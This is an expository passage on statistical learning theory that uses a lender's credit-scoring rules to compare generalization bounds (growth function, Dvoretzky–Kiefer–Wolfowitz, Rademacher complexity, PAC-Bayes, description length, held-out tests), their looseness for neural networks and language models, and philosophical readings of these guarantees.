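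The attack needs unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a deterministic method can match the randomized ones against an analyst with realistic computing power by extracting random-looking bits from the sample. A lender that accidentally misleads itself is a much smaller threat than either kind of analyst, so some rounding or noise is probably worthwhile even without a proof for the lender's exact case.

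Limiting how often results feed back into new rules also helps. The example had two rounds, one for the 1,000 guesses and one for the vote. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) aims to bound the number of rounds by inspecting an analyst's program before it runs. With that bound, one can choose a suitable way of answering the program's queries and compute an error bound in advance.

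#### Fresh records for each candidate

If new records keep arriving, the lender can freeze each candidate rule and then test it on records collected afterwards. It still has to divide δ among the candidates. It can give the j-th candidate δ/(j(j+1)) without knowing how many there will be, since these shares never add up to more than δ. If each candidate is tested on 1,000 fresh records, the margin is 4.7 points for the first and 6.5 for the tenth.

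*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly divides the failure probability across candidates and metrics to decide whether an AI agent may adopt changes to itself. Its guarantee fails if the agent keeps reusing one fixed sample. Repeatedly checking a single candidate as records accumulate is a separate problem. Confidence sequences address it with margins that hold at all times simultaneously, and alpha spending addresses it by dividing δ over the interim checks.

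## How loose the numbers are, and what to use instead

The quickest way to judge a bound is to put numbers into it. A margin of 1 or more on an error rate is worthless, and a smaller one can still be too wide to affect a decision. Suppose the lender searches its linear class and finds a rule with a measured error of 14.9%, which is 6.1 points lower than the error from approving everyone. If the margin is above 0.061, the rule could still be worse than approving everyone. The bound is also less useful if a held-out test, which needs only Hoeffding's inequality, gives a smaller margin.

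For the linear class, the tightest additive margin of 0.076 is too wide, while testing on a held-out half gave 0.019.

### Cut-offs on a fixed score

Counting labelings works much better for small classes. The existing rule adds up a weighted score and approves everyone above a cut-off. Suppose the lender keeps the weights, which it chose before drawing the sample, and changes only the cut-off. The possible rules then form a class of thresholds, which can label n applicants in n + 1 ways. The basic theorem gives a margin of 0.107 at n = 10,000, and using a ghost sample of size 11n lowers it to 0.030.

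For acceptance rates, an older result does better still. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the measured distribution of a single number can stray from the true one. The probability that the measured and true acceptance rates differ by more than ε at any cut-off is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²).

This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for one classifier, so a margin of 0.0136 holds for all cut-offs at once. Bartl and Mendelson (2023) note in *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* that the factor 2 cannot be improved.

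The margin must be slightly wider to cover infinitely many cut-offs than to cover one. Hoeffding's inequality obscures this difference because it is loose for a single cut-off. By the normal approximation, one fixed cut-off that accepts half of all applicants has a margin of 0.0098, so covering the rest adds about 0.4 percentage points. The increase is small because neighboring cut-offs make almost the same decisions, which the union bound ignores.

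For error rates, the inequality applies separately to approved defaulters and rejected repayers, the two kinds of error. The two margins add up to 0.030, the same as the margin from the growth function.

The inequality is most useful for fairness. Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a separate cut-off for each group, and we can apply the inequality within each group by conditioning on membership. With δ split between the two groups, the margin is 0.047 for the minority and 0.016 for the majority. The measured demographic parity gap is therefore within 0.062 of the true gap for every pair of cut-offs at once, compared with 0.29 for the whole linear class and 0.045 for one rule fixed in advance. The lender can adjust the two cut-offs until the measured gap is zero and still guarantee a true gap of at most about six percentage points. For the equal opportunity gap, the margin over all pairs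 is 0.073.

None of this holds if the lender fits the weights to the same records it uses to choose the cut-offs. It can instead fit new weights on half of the records and choose the cut-offs on the other half. The margin for the demographic parity gap is then 0.088, about the same as the earlier margin for testing 20 candidate rules on half the data.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the most common kind, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most of order W · L · log W. The paper also constructs networks that reach order W · L · log(W/L), so the bound is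 close to the best possible.

Suppose the lender replaces its linear rule with a network that has two hidden layers of 100 units each. The network has 11,201 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the paper's explicit formula gives an upper bound on its VC dimension of about 352,000, or 31 times the number of weights. Part of the excess comes from depth. In the formula, a weight near the input counts again in every later layer, because changing it changes the inputs to all later units.

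With 10,000 applicants, this gives no guarantee. For a margin of 5 points, the tightest additive form would need about 870 million applicants. Bartlett and colleagues also bound the growth function directly, which reduces the number to about 84 million. A held-out test needs 738 applicants for the same margin, regardless of the network.

#### Fitting random labels

Better constants would not solve this. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts 2017 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which networks of the kind used in practice easily fit random data. Suppose the lender's network can fit any outcomes for the 10,000 applicants, and the outcomes are coin flips. Some network in the class then has a measured error of zero and a true error of 50%. A bound based on the growth function holds for every population, including this one, so it cannot be below 0.5 for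 this class and sample size. Yet the same networks can predict well when trained on real outcomes.

Many researchers responded by shrinking the class to networks that training reaches, for instance those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on a five-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error to about a third and make the bounds more than six times as large. The problem was less severe when the network was trained on larger batches.

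#### A case where every uniform bound is nearly empty

Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that in some cases no choice of class would help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with far more features than records.

1. The outcome y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few features carry a weak signal that always points toward the correct outcome. The other D features are pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 32/D.
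2. The learner starts with all weights at zero and, for each record, adds y times that record's features to the weights.
3. For a new person, the signal pushes the score 4 units in the correct direction. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32 · √(n/D). With 10,000 records and ten million noise features this is about 1, so the classifier errs on roughly one new person in 25,000.
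4. For a person in the sample, the weights contain that person's own noise, which adds about 32 more units in the correct direction. The measured error is zero.
5. Now reverse the sign of every noise feature in the sample. The signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier is wrong about every record.

The reversed sample is just as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform bound may fail on samples with a total probability of up to δ. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound must hold for both a sample and its reversal with probability at least 1/2. So some classifier that the learner would produce has a true error near 0 but a measured error of 100% on a sample where the bound must hold. The uniform deviation is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only accurate classifiers that the learner could output.

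They found the same behavior in a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, even with 60,000 points, although its test error kept falling as the sample grew.

#### The replies

In this construction, the misleading sample makes a good classifier look bad, whereas the lender worries about a bad classifier looking good. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reply that no such result is possible for one-sided convergence, which limits only how far the true error can exceed the measured one. If every classifier in the class has a true error of at most ε, the true error can't exceed the measured error by more than ε. This is correct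 but doesn't give the lender a bound, because it assumes that every classifier in the class has low true error. Nagarajan and Kolter had already limited their claim to two-sided bounds, and noted that existing techniques are hard to make purely one-sided.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the learned classifier. In the linear example, a natural stand-in has the noise weights set to zero. It belongs to a small class, so its measured error is reliable, and it rarely disagrees with the original on new people. One can bound the stand-in's error and add the difference between the two classifiers' errors. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this stand-in and thought that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original works. This hardly matters to the lender, which could use the stand-in instead.

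*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable on every distribution, but it need not explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

Ebtekar and colleagues write that it remains unclear, after much investigation, whether explanations of this kind apply to practical networks, and they cite evidence on both sides. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that worst-case counting is often too coarse for deep learning practice. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) states that stability bounds, which limit how much one record can change the learned classifier, can also be vacuous for models that fit their training data perfectly.

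### Three tighter bounds

#### Counting bits

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that bounds which divide δ unequally among the classifiers in a countable class explain much of what VC dimension does not. If classifier h receives a fraction π(h) of δ, its true error exceeds its measured error by at most

√( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

A classifier that takes C bits to store can receive a share of 2⁻ᶜ, so each bit adds ln 2 to the numerator. The bound then depends on the length of the chosen classifier's description in a code fixed beforehand, instead of on the size of the class.

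This helps the lender more than the growth function does. With 32 bits for each of the ten weights, the margin was 0.106. If the lender commits to 8-bit weights before seeing the sample, the margin falls to 0.054, and a rule with a measured error of 14.9% has a true error of at most 20.3%, which is finally lower than the error from approving everyone. Rounding the weights may raise the measured error, but the lender can see by how much. At 16 bits per weight, the margin is 0.076, the same as the growth function's.

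#### Measuring how well the class fits noise

The growth function is calculated for the worst possible arrangement of applicants, but Rademacher complexity, which appeared earlier as a step in a proof, can be measured on the actual sample. To measure it, we replace the applicants' outcomes with coin flips, find the linear rule that fits the flips best, and record how far its error falls below 50%. The sample's Rademacher complexity for error rates is the average of this shortfall over many rounds of coin flips.

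Replacing one applicant changes the complexity by at most 1/(2n), so McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of twice the measured complexity plus twice the 0.0136 from Hoeffding's inequality. In the population with ten equally common kinds of applicant, the best fit to coin flips is wrong about 48.7% of the time, so the margin is 0.025 + 0.027 = 0.052. Other populations can have larger margins.

The lender has to find the best fit exactly, which is computationally hard in general for linear rules. An approximate search underestimates the flexibility of the class, so the margin may be too narrow. For a network that can fit any labels, the measured complexity is 0.5 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

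#### PAC-Bayes

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a randomized rule that draws a classifier from a distribution Q chosen after seeing the data. The lender must fix another distribution P, the prior, beforehand. One standard version gives the margin

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where KL(Q‖P) is the average, over classifiers drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities under Q and P. Wilson explains the gain over counting bits: if any classifier from Q will do, there is no need to pay for specifying exactly one.

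For example, let P give each of the ten weights an independent normal distribution centered on the existing rule's value. Suppose the lender's Q is centered one of P's standard deviations away for every weight and is ten times narrower. Each weight then contributes 2.3 to the KL term, and the margin is 0.040. This margin applies to the average error of the randomized rule, not to the error of any single classifier drawn from Q. A poor prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous.

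#### The methods side by side

The table gives the margins for 10,000 applicants, and each column is a separate guarantee at 95% confidence. It uses the example above for PAC-Bayes and the population with ten kinds of applicant for Rademacher complexity.

| Method | What the lender must supply | Error rate | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth function, ghost sample of 11n | The VC dimension | 0.076 | 0.29 |
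| Counting bits | 8-bit weights, decided in advance | 0.054 | 0.18 |
| Rademacher complexity | Exact best fits to coin flips | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| PAC-Bayes, randomized rule | A prior chosen in advance | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| Fixed score, one cut-off per group | A score chosen in advance | 0.038 | 0.062 |
| Held-out half, 20 candidates | 5,000 unused records | 0.026 | 0.086 |
| Held-out half, one rule | 5,000 unused records | 0.019 | 0.064 |

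For classifiers that apply separate cut-offs to a fixed score, the whole-class bound on the demographic parity gap is about as tight as the bound from holding out half the data. Whole-class bounds are still useful when the lender can't avoid reusing its test set.

### Certificates for large models

The bit-counting formula shows why certificates for networks need so much data. With 10,000 applicants and a margin of 5 points, the lender can certify only a classifier that can be described in about 68 bits, or less than nine bytes. A trillion independent examples would allow about 900 megabytes. Wilson's recipe is to train a model in any way, measure its training loss, compress the model, and put the file size into the bound. Researchers have obtained non-vacuous guarantees for models with billions of parameters with bounds of this type. For language models they had to adapt the bounds, because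 the loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures size using the roughly 10,000 internal features that a model activates, rather than using its weights. The table gives losses in bits, and lower is better. The last column is the loss from guessing uniformly among all the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary.

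| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds are non-vacuous, but that only means they are better than guessing. The guaranteed losses are at least about twice the measured ones. If the 200,000 calibration items were independent and no loss exceeded 20 bits, Hoeffding's inequality would give a finished model's loss to within about 0.06 bits. Both models are also small and old compared with the systems people now use.

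Many people adapt a language model by changing its prompt and leaving its weights alone. The class is then finite, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that it is so large that bounds which treat all prompts alike can be vacuous on small samples. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, bit counting gives a margin above 1 with 100 test cases and 0.105 with 10,000. If a prior favored sensible prompts and gave the chosen one a probability of one in a billion, the margin with 100 cases would fall to 0.34.

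Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization". On this view, a flexible class is harmless if the learner prefers some of its members, such as those that compress well. Ebtekar and colleagues object that such a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem, and that nothing in the bound explains why real problems should favor compressible networks. For the lender, the two positions are compatible, because the bound holds for any preference fixed in advance but is small only if that preference suits the problem.

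### What philosophers make of the guarantees

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to being proved wrong, and that a better theory is more open to it. No data can contradict a class that shatters every set of points, because some classifier in the class fits any labels. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) therefore compares the VC dimension with a "dimension" that Popper defined in 1934, which is one less than the size of the smallest set of points that can contradict the theory.

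Popper's dimension and the VC dimension have similar definitions but give different numbers. Three applicants on a line in feature space, with only the middle one rejected, are enough to show that no linear rule fits. Popper's dimension is therefore 2 for linear rules on any number of features, whereas the VC dimension is 10 for the lender's nine features. Popper also regarded sine curves as simple, although their VC dimension is infinite.

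Corfield and colleagues consider two readings. Popper may have made a mistake, which measurement error would partly excuse, since nobody observes three points exactly in line. Or he may have been describing a different activity, because a scientist searches for the one case that breaks a theory, while the lender receives applicants at random and wants to be right about most of them. The second reading also shows a limit of the 95% guarantee, which gives no protection against someone who searches for the applicants a rule gets wrong.

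Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls the justification these guarantees provide model-relative. A small VC dimension ensures that the rule with the lowest measured error is close to the best in the class, but the best in the class may be poor. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit, but at x = 0 they give 0 and 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, and the union bound would give the same guarantee for either class if it had been fixed in advance.

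Sterkenburg nevertheless gives a means-ends argument for simplicity. Someone who wants a guarantee relative to their assumptions must express those assumptions as a class of finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The argument favors simple classes, not simple classifiers, since a class of a few very complicated rules can have just as strong a guarantee as a class of a few simple ones. In practice, what the lender knows about its applicants favors a richer class, because a very simple class may contain no good rule.

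Sterkenburg's 2025 sequel extends the argument to learners that choose among several classes by adding each class's margin to its measured error. For the lender's linear rules (d = 10) and curved rules with 55 weights, the margins are 0.076 and 0.162 after splitting δ. Such a learner would switch to the curved rules only if they lowered the measured error by at least 8.5 points. If the truth is simple, the lender gets a much narrower margin than it would by searching the larger class directly, and otherwise it loses very little. The argument covers classical methods. Sterkenburg leaves open how far it extends to deep learning, where very complex classes without any explicit penalty often predict well.

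The sequel also discusses how to get from the 95%, which applies before the lender draws its sample, to a belief about one particular rule. One option, due to Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the measured error is close to the true one or something improbable has happened, and to dismiss the second possibility. The other, associated with Jerzy Neyman, is to always act as if the two errors were close, which is wrong at most 5% of the time in the long run. A held-out test narrows the margin, but the lender still needs one of these arguments to apply it to a particular rule.
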